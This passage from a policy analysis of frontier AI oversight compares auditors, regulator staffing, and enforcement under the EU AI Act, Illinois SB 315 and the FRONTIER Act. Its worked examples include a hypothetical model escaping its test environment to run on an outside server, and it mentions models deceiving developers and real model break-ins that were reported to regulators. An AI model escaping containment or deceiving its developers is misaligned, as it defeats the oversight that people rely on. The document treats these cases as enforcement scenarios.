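There is a good argument for giving auditors some immunity, because the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed their assets or insurance, and few firms might enter the market without protection. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for gross negligence at several times its fee, and protect warnings made in good faith. An IVO would then pay damages for careless reassurance without necessarily being ruined.

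The bill also sets no fines for IVOs. It bars them from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in their reports, but the civil penalties in that section apply only to developers. Apart from general laws against lying to the government, the main sanction for a dishonest IVO is losing its licence.

#### Would anyone revoke a licence?

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron had to find other jobs.

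Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which made it harder to threaten any of them with the same fate. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters it had sold. Prosecutors agreed not to seek a conviction if the firm paid $456 million and met other conditions. Many observers thought the government was afraid of reducing the Big Four to three.

The market for IVOs could be even smaller, because only a handful of developers would need one. If one of two IVOs lost its licence, the other might not have enough staff to take on its clients. The bill sets no grace period for finding a replacement, and a developer without an IVO could face a penalty of $1 million a day. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, so Congress would at least know about a shortage.

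The bill requires revocation once the Under Secretary makes certain findings, but an official who knows that a finding will destroy one of only two IVOs has the same reason to avoid making it as an auditor who knows that a finding will shut down a model. Mandatory revocation might therefore lead to fewer findings against IVOs.

Gujarat's experience is another reason not to rely on revocation. Its regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but auditors filed false readings anyway because hardly anyone checked. For an IVO, frequent rechecks followed by modest sanctions would probably be a better deterrent than a small chance of revocation. The Under Secretary's power to write rules on corrective action may allow lighter measures, such as making the IVO repeat a poor assessment at its own expense, barring it from taking new clients, or removing the partner who signed the report.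 Fining an IVO would probably need an amendment.

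## Do regulators have the capacity to act on findings?

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to act on an auditor's finding about a frontier model and staff who could check the finding, but it may have too few people to handle several contested cases at once. US regulators are further behind. The federal government's testing centre is small and cannot order a developer to do anything, New York began hiring specialists only this autumn, and the Illinois law does not require the state to hire any.

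### From a bad report to a checked repair

Suppose an auditor reports that a model's filter misses half of all requests for help with biological weapons. The regulator then has five tasks.

| Task | Skills needed | Access and computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the report | Machine learning and, for this finding, biology | The unredacted report and the auditor's test records |
| Reproduce the result | Designing and running model tests | The same version of the model and filter; modest computing, in a secure facility if the tests are classified |
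| Decide what to do | Risk analysis, law, and an official willing to sign | Data on who uses the model and what a restriction would disrupt |
| Defend the decision in court | Litigation, and experts who can testify | Saved test results and, ideally, a preserved copy of the model |
| Check the repair | The same testing skills | The new version, and test questions the developer has not seen |

Illinois officials would have trouble with the first task, because they receive only the redacted report.

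Checking a repair can take weeks. If a developer says its new filter misses fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, the regulator must test it on about 300 new ones, with no misses, to be 95% confident that the claim is true. If one biologist spends an hour writing each request and judging the answer, the work takes about eight weeks. A 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire before the biologist finished.

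The computing for those 300 requests would cost very little. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) likewise expects a federal evaluator to spend less on raw computing than on scarce experts and on secure systems for classified work.

### The EU's AI Office

The two most relevant AI Office units handle compliance and the safety of the most advanced models. They employ 71 people in total, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Agence Europe reports that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission also tendered about €9 million in contracts in 2025 for outside help with testing models.

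According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The planned posts would bring the two units to about 111 people, some of whom will have other work. The digital omnibus made the office responsible for many AI products as well as models, including those products built by the company that made the underlying model.

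The EU AI Office has been slow to hire at times. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted researchers from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

Litigation could strain the AI Office more than testing does. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience from EU competition cases. The AI Office can use the Commission's lawyers, but its own engineers would have to explain the evidence to them, which could leave less time for testing.

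The EU budget pays for the AI Office's work. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income, but the AI Act has no such fee. A fee would let the office grow with the number of models, without competing for money with the Commission's other work.

### The US testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. Developers take part voluntarily. If CAISI found a serious danger, another part of the government would have to act.

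Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. The increase would fund 34 new positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase, compared with four without it.

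CAISI has published few evaluations. If five developers each had to produce an independent assessment every six months, officials would receive ten reports a year, each perhaps containing several findings worth retesting. CAISI may do a good deal of testing that it never publishes, so the published count probably understates its capacity.

The request has political support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that a House draft in June proposed $725 million in total for NIST's laboratories, close to the $729 million requested. Even $27 million for CAISI would be small compared with what the companies spend. A developer enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier only after spending $10 billion on AI in three years, an annual average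 of more than 120 times CAISI's requested budget.

According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the system of private assessors. The summary of the Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such funding. The bill would charge large developers a registration fee, but its Under Secretary would need staff to write rules, license assessors and review disputed redactions. Congress should settle that office's budget before the deadlines start to run.

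### Illinois and New York

Both states make large developers pay for their own oversight. According to the Illinois General Assembly, each developer in Illinois pays the emergency management agency a pro rata share of the estimated cost of administering the Act, plus any deficit from earlier years. The agency can therefore hire an expert this year and recover the cost later. But the Act doesn't specify whether the attorney general, who has to bring the lawsuits, can use the fees.

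The agency is large. Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Senate Bill SB2579* (2025) proposed $2.2 billion for it for the year starting July 2025, about $1.6 billion of it from federal funds. It has some experience of technical oversight from monitoring the state's nuclear plants, but testing AI models requires different skills. The Act does not create a specialist AI office in the agency or give it the power to test a model.

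New York has set up two specialist teams. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, receives developers' registrations and incident reports. Its first full-time hire, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, and began hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

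DIGIT may not be able to concentrate on frontier models. The National Law Review reported that the office, as the governor proposed it, would also handle online safety and technology governance more broadly. According to the law's text on the New York State Senate's website, developers' payments cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the frontier AI rules, so at least that part of DIGIT's work has its own funding.

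New York's Department of Financial Services has built a specialist team before. In 2022 it gained the power to charge cryptocurrency firms for their supervision, and its head said the money would pay for staff with the right expertise (CoinGeek's *NYDFS gets additional oversight authority over digital currency firms*). The department has testified that it tripled its virtual-currency team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. That is encouraging, though far fewer people can test a frontier model than understand cryptocurrency.

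States could also pool what they learn. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. One state's expert could then help several others, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Having more staff helps only if the regulator acts on what they find. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment on the effect of more inspections, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, the Indian state where some of the same researchers had run the trial of auditors. The researchers chose about half of 960 industrial plants at random, and the regulator roughly doubled its inspections there. It also had to spread the extra visits at random,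 without favouring the plants its officials suspected.

The regulator caught more violations and sent these plants more citations, but it did not impose its severe penalties more often. Average pollution hardly changed, and only slightly more plants met the legal limits.

One reason is that the regulator reserved its most severe penalties, closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity, for extreme polluters. These penalties stop production and put people out of work, so they look excessive for a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator had few moderate penalties. Most of the extra violations were not extreme. A plant that expected only another letter had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

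The random visits also missed many of the worst plants. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Inspections chosen by officials cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a statistical model built on the trial, so it is less certain than the direct comparison between the two groups of plants.

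A frontier AI regulator has only a few companies to watch, so it does not need to guess which to visit, but it must choose which findings to retest. Experienced staff would probably choose better than random selection would, although some random checks help catch dishonest auditors. The lack of moderate penalties is the more worrying parallel. If a regulator's only strong response is to take a model offline, hiring 40 more engineers may mostly lead it to send more letters.

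### Dependence on the developers

CAISI has no legal right to test an unreleased model, so it needs the developer's cooperation. The AI Office can demand access, but the EU still benefits from voluntary offers. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff. A regulator that relies on such offers may hesitate to anger the company making them.

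Regulators also depend on developers for knowledge. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with frontier developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Khan accepts that some reliance on developers is unavoidable but warns that whoever defines the measurement also defines what counts as dangerous. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

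People who can test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and can usually earn much more by going back. NIST's request includes $143,913 or $169,279 a year for a research scientist, and leading developers often pay several times as much. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Special rules can speed up hiring, but Khan notes that they do not close the pay gap.

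An official who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. Khan recommends recusal rules, barriers against conflicts of interest, and waiting periods before people move between regulator and developer. Long waiting periods would make regulatory jobs, which pay comparatively badly, even less attractive, so regulators should probably reserve them for senior decision-makers. Keeping testers off cases that involve a recent or likely future employer may be enough.

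### Secrecy about federal testing

The public knows little about how well the US government tests models, partly because the administration has kept its voluntary framework secret. Even the government researchers' verdict on Fable 5's safeguards reached the public through Anthropic.

The government must keep some details of its tests secret, but it could safely publish how many models it tested, how long each test took, how many specialists worked on each one, and how often developers disagreed with the results. Congress needs those figures to judge whether CAISI has enough money.

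### Can private assessors make up for a thin agency?

Supporters of private assessors reasonably argue that an independent verification organization (IVO) can pay higher salaries than the government because it charges the developer. It can also keep a team inside the developer all year, while officials examine only the reports that worry them.

The trial of auditors in Gujarat supports this view to some extent, because plants polluted less once their auditors reported honestly. But the auditors were honest partly because someone rechecked their work, and their reports mattered because the regulator might close the dirtiest plants. An IVO would also need an agency to recheck its work and act on its reports.

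There may also be too few assessors. Khan thinks a pool of qualified auditors does not meaningfully exist yet, and Christoph says independent evaluators are in even shorter supply than the AI Office's own staff. IVOs would recruit from the same small group as CAISI and the developers, so they might take specialists from the regulator. The Government Accountability Office's yearly reports under the FRONTIER Act would reveal a shortage and cover assessors' independence from the AI industry, but would not increase the supply. OpenAI's proposal includes grants for new assessment organisations, which Khan thinks are probably necessary.

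Khan also suggests that Congress consider letting the government assess developers itself. Private assessors are useful when there are too many companies for officials to handle, but she counts only about five frontier laboratories. METR has six people with deep access at Anthropic. A government team of that size at each laboratory would require 30 people, slightly fewer than the number of new posts NIST has requested for CAISI. Finding 30 qualified people willing to work for government pay would be difficult, and they would have little time for other work.

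A regulator's missed deadline is especially dangerous if the law treats it as approval. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, but a developer could release a model without one if CAISI ran out of time. Models would therefore be more likely to skip evaluation when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems fair if the law also caps the number of extensions.

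Rechecking private assessors' work would take fewer people than replacing them. Suppose five developers each receive two reports a year with ten serious findings in each, and the agency retests a fifth of them. Those 20 retests, at eight specialist-weeks each, would occupy three or four full-time testers. The agency would need several times that number to cover biology, hacking and model behaviour, deal with emergencies and support its lawyers, but 34 new posts would be a reasonable start. Until governments can pay enough to assess every developer themselves, rechecking private assessors' work looks like the more realistic choice. If the Government Accountability Office found too few independent IVOs, the case for government assessment would be much stronger.

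## Which consequence should follow which finding?

When a developer admits to a weakness, a regulator should usually set a deadline for fixing it, and impose harsher penalties only if the developer misses the deadline. If a catastrophe could happen before the deadline, the regulator should go straight to stronger measures. A developer should face much harsher consequences for hiding a weakness than for admitting to one. The EU AI Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act each follow these rules only partly.

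### Persuasion first

The idea of starting gently comes largely from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Scholars had long argued over whether companies obey the law because they fear punishment or because officials persuade them to. According to Baldwin and Black's *Really responsive regulation* (2008), Ayres and Braithwaite thought this argument "sterile" and asked instead when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish.

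Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate if the company does not respond. They arranged the options in a pyramid, with those a regulator should use most often at the bottom. From the bottom up, these are persuasion, a warning, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and withdrawal of the licence. A company that knows it could lose its licence has a reason to take persuasion seriously. The regulator should explain its disapproval, treat the company with respect, and ease off once the company makes a genuine effort.

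Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar pyramid for whole industries. Governments should first let an industry regulate itself. If that fails, they should try "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. Governments should impose detailed rules of their own only if that also fails. Frontier AI has followed this path so far. Developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and then California, New York and Illinois made the frameworks binding. But in Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, a regulator also approves each company's rules. The three states left that step out, so a developer can comply with a weak framework.

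John Braithwaite's website lists several studies as evidence that the approach works. One of them, a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, found that combinations of measures deterred companies more consistently than single measures. This fits the pyramid, but it does not show that escalating step by step works better than starting with a fine.

### What if there is no second chance?

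Escalation suits small breaches that a company might repeat, because the regulator can learn from how the company responds each time. It works badly when a single failure could be an irreversible disaster. If a weak safeguard carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, a regulator that spends six months on letters and small fines accepts a nearly 6% chance of catastrophe over that period.

In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) reject gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent and irreversible loss, or where a regulator gets only one chance to influence a company, as with small firms that inspectors rarely visit. The second objection hardly applies to frontier AI, because a regulator would deal with the same few developers every year.

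One reply is that a regulator can start higher up the pyramid when the danger is great. Baldwin and Black describe starting at the bottom as a presumption, which a regulator could set aside in an emergency. They also cite an argument from tax collection research that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because people cooperate more with an authority they consider fair. Audits need that cooperation because they depend on staff speaking openly, but preserving it is a poor reason to delay tougher measures if a model could cause a disaster next week.

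After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise their own standards. Gunningham and Sinclair describe how the institute used education, pressure from other companies and increasingly threatening letters to deal with companies that lagged behind. In one case it gave up after five years and turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close the plant.

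So gradual escalation can work in a dangerous industry, at least for problems that are not about to cause an accident. But five years is far too long for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. Each step needs a short deadline, and the regulator should estimate the risk of waiting before it chooses which step to start with.

Baldwin and Black raise two further problems. Competition may influence a company more than the regulator does, which is a concern if developers think they are in a race. Harsh measures can also damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. However, after the June export controls, Anthropic promised government evaluators more access, though it was trying to get the controls lifted at the time.

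The laws differ in which steps they provide. The EU has most of them, from structured dialogue to fines and withdrawal, though the Commission can skip the dialogue in an emergency. Illinois has modest fines and nothing stronger. For a developer with inadequate safeguards, the FRONTIER Act starts with a written exchange and ends with an emergency order, with little in between. Gunningham and Sinclair warn about this kind of gap and think governments should fill it.

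### Why hiding a weakness should cost more

If the penalty for a small offence is as high as the penalty for a serious one, an offender has no reason to stop at the small one. Economists call the deterrent effect of a gap between the two penalties marginal deterrence. For audits, the important gap is between the penalty for having a weakness and the penalty for hiding it. If hiding a weakness adds nothing to the penalty, a developer loses nothing by hiding it and may avoid the penalty if nobody notices.

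How much more should hiding cost? Suppose that:

- admitting to a weakness costs the developer D, including any fine, the repair and lost business;
- if the developer hides the weakness, the auditor finds it with probability p;
- a developer that gets caught pays D anyway, plus an extra penalty H for hiding it.

A developer that hides a weakness faces an average penalty of p × (D + H), where p is the chance of being caught, D is the penalty for the weakness, and H is the extra penalty for hiding it. Admitting the weakness brings a smaller penalty than this only if H is greater than D × (1 − p) / p.

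If the auditor has a 50% chance of finding the weakness, the extra penalty for deception must exceed D, the developer's loss from admitting the problem. At 25% it must exceed three times D, and at 10% nine times D. An extra penalty equal to D is therefore too low unless auditors find more than half of what developers hide.

Admitting a weakness can be expensive even if the regulator doesn't penalize it. In the earlier example, a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue loses about $83 million by delaying a release by a month. If fixing the weakness takes that month and p is 25%, the extra penalty must exceed about $250 million. The EU's maximum fine for a developer of that size is about $150 million. A regulator can narrow this gap by helping the developer fix the weakness quickly, or by letting it release the model with the risky uses blocked.

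Rule-breaking that is easy to hide can become common and hard to measure. Baldwin and Black describe how officials in England relied on fishing crews to report their own catches because inspectors could check very few of them. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could tell how many boats were breaking the rules. An auditor who sees only the test results that a developer chooses to share is in a similar position.

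The EU's maximum fine is the same for breaking the rules and for misleading the Commission, but the Commission could reserve the largest fines for deception and fine admitted weaknesses lightly. Illinois also has a single scale, but its $1 million maximum leaves little room to fine deception more heavily.

Because the FRONTIER Act's penalties accrue daily, a developer that hides a breach of its framework can owe more than one that admits it early, although nobody planned this difference. A developer that admits the breach after ten days faces at most $10 million, while one that hides it for 300 days faces up to $300 million. The penalties apply only to violations, however, and having inadequate safeguards is not a violation.

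A developer that overlooks some records and promptly corrects the mistake has not hidden anything, so it should not pay the extra penalty for concealment. Admitting a weakness should reduce the fine without removing the duty to fix it. Otherwise a developer could keep neglecting security by admitting the weakness every year and paying the reduced fine.

Refusing an auditor access is easy to notice, so the penalty doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. Like the penalty for skipping an audit, it only has to exceed the developer's expected loss from a bad finding.

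### Four findings under three laws

The table applies the three laws to one invented company, a very large developer that sells its models in Illinois and the EU.

- **Missed security control.** The developer's framework promises that two people must approve any copying of model weights. An auditor finds that one person can do it alone.
- **Weak biological safeguards.** An assessor concludes that a released model's filter misses too many requests for help with biological weapons, but sees no imminent danger. The developer has kept every promise in its framework.
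- **Refused access.** The developer will not show an auditor its test records.
- **Escaped model.** An unreleased model gets out of its test environment and runs on an outside server for two days. Nobody is hurt.

The entries follow the texts from the European Commission, the Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act's dates are counted from the day it becomes law, and the EU dates apply to models that reached the market in August 2025 or later.

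| Finding | Law | Available consequence | Who decides | Earliest date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed security control | EU AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if security is inadequate | Commission | August 2026 | A broken promise is not enough by itself |
| | Illinois SB 315 | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Court, if the attorney general sues | January 2028 | The developer may redact security details from the state's copy of the report |
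| | FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day; court order to comply | Court, if a federal or participating state attorney general sues | 1 year after enactment | A lawsuit may take months |
| Weak biological safeguards | EU AI Act | Request for better safeguards; fine for ignoring it | Commission | August 2026 | The Commission must evaluate the model first |
| | Illinois SB 315 | None | Nobody | None | The audit does not ask whether safeguards are good enough |
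| | FRONTIER Act | Written reply and published report | The IVO judges the safeguards; the developer decides what to do | About 18 months after enactment | No clear duty to fix the problem |
| Refused access | EU AI Act | Fine of up to 3% or €15 million for refusing the Commission | Commission | August 2026 | No fine just for refusing an evaluator under the voluntary Code |
| | Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if no audit takes place | Court, if the attorney general sues | January 2028 | The law does not list partial refusal as a violation |
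| | FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day; court order to give access | Court, if a federal or participating state attorney general sues | 1 year after enactment; about 18 months for an IVO | The developer can keep releasing models during the case |
| Escaped model | EU AI Act | Possibly a fine or interim measures | Commission | August 2026 | The Act may not cover unreleased models |
| | Illinois SB 315 | None for the escape; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for not reporting a qualifying incident | Court, if the attorney general sues | January 2027 | An escape that injures nobody often does not qualify |
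| | FRONTIER Act | Emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | On enactment | No order unless the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

The 18 months assume that the Under Secretary licenses an IVO as soon as the licensing rules are due.

All three laws can punish the missed security control, but only the EU could require better biological safeguards. The weak biological filter may nevertheless be far more dangerous than the missed control. Failure to implement a promised control is easier to prove than a safeguard's inadequacy, and lawmakers seem to have attached penalties to what courts can easily judge.

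#### The missed security control

This finding suits the pyramid well, since the fault is clear and the repair is cheap. A regulator could give the developer two weeks to install the control before daily fines begin. If the developer self-reported the fault, it should pay no fine for a first lapse. If someone had already used the fault to steal the weights, the regulator would have to act much faster.

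#### The weak biological safeguards

If an audit finds that a model's filter for risky biology questions is inadequate, the regulator should be able to order a repair by a fixed date and restrict those questions in the meantime. If the developer misses the date, the regulator could extend the restriction to the whole model. Experts may disagree about whether a filter is good enough, so the developer should be able to contest the finding quickly before independent specialists while the temporary limits stay in place.

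The FRONTIER Act does not provide for this order. An extra assessment would not replace it, because a second critical report would lead to the same written exchange as the first. Illinois lawmakers would first have to require an adequacy assessment.

#### The refused access

If a developer denies the auditor access, a ban on new releases until it relents would work better than a fine alone. The ban would be similar to the growth cap on Wells Fargo. The developer could end it at any time by opening its records, so the regulator would not have to guess how large a penalty is enough.

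Some refusals are honest disputes about security. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer impose security rules on an IVO if the rules are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect the developer's secrets. Someone would have to decide within days whether a particular rule met that standard. The bill also requires the IVO to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so a partial refusal would at least be on record.

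#### The escaped model

Here the regulator should start with one of the most severe consequences, a short halt to all use of the model until outsiders have checked how the developer contains it. The two days without injuries may have been luck. The halt need not imply that anyone was at fault.

Whether to fine the developer is a separate decision. If it took reasonable precautions and reported the escape promptly, a large fine would mainly discourage other developers from reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, and regulators should want developers to keep doing so.

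The laws treat such reports differently. Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape without injuries might still qualify if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, so the developer would have to report this escape within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment if the developer had an IVO. The federal definition is better because it includes escapes that harm nobody, which are the most useful warnings.

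### Should good results earn a reward?

Regulators can also reward developers that do well. An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have protected certified developers in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have issued the certificates.

If a developer faces a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion in damages, full protection from those damages is worth $10 million a year. That could persuade a developer to accept an audit that no law requires. Protection also gives careful companies some certainty, since a jury might otherwise hold them liable for a harm they took every recognised step to prevent.

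Fully protecting certified developers from lawsuits may leave victims with nothing. It also gives developers less reason to do more than certification requires, even if their own staff find a danger that the certifier missed. The FRONTIER Act protects the IVO from most lawsuits but does not protect the developer. If Congress extended that protection to developers, the victims of a catastrophe might have nobody to sue.

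#### Buying a lenient certificate

A valuable certificate gives developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of passing with a careful certifier and a 95% chance with a lenient one. If the certificate is worth $10 million, the lenient certifier is worth $3.5 million more to the developer and can charge a higher fee for worse work. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings for much smaller sums when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

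A reward for a clean report also works as a penalty for a bad one. If a developer would lose a $10 million certificate by admitting to a weakness, it has $10 million more reason to hide it. By the earlier formula, if auditors find a quarter of hidden weaknesses, the extra penalty for hiding one must rise by $30 million to compensate.

Lawmakers could limit these problems by letting a regulator assign the certifier and by making the certificate evidence of reasonable care that victims can rebut, rather than a complete defence. A developer should lose the protection if it misled the certifier, ignored a recommendation or changed the model significantly after certification. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection, for researchers and auditors who work in good faith and follow best practices, and want it to avoid "a liability gap".

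#### Lighter audits and cheaper insurance

A regulator could audit developers with good records less often, as is common in other industries, but last year's clean report is weak evidence about a model that didn't exist then. Brundage and colleagues distinguish matters that change slowly, such as governance, from models and software that can change within days. A developer with a good record could reasonably have its governance reviewed every two years instead of every year, as long as someone still tested each new model.

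Cheaper insurance is a safer reward than legal immunity, because an insurer that trusts a lenient certificate loses its own money. After a few bad claims, it would stop giving discounts to that auditor's clients. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and some may exclude such losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for these exclusions quickly, to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks, and to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

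Honest reporting followed by prompt repair is probably the best thing to reward. A regulator could cut the fine for a breach that the developer reported before the auditor found it, and cut it again if the repair passed an independent test. The developer would then gain nothing from choosing an auditor who overlooks problems, since it would earn the discount only by reporting a problem itself.
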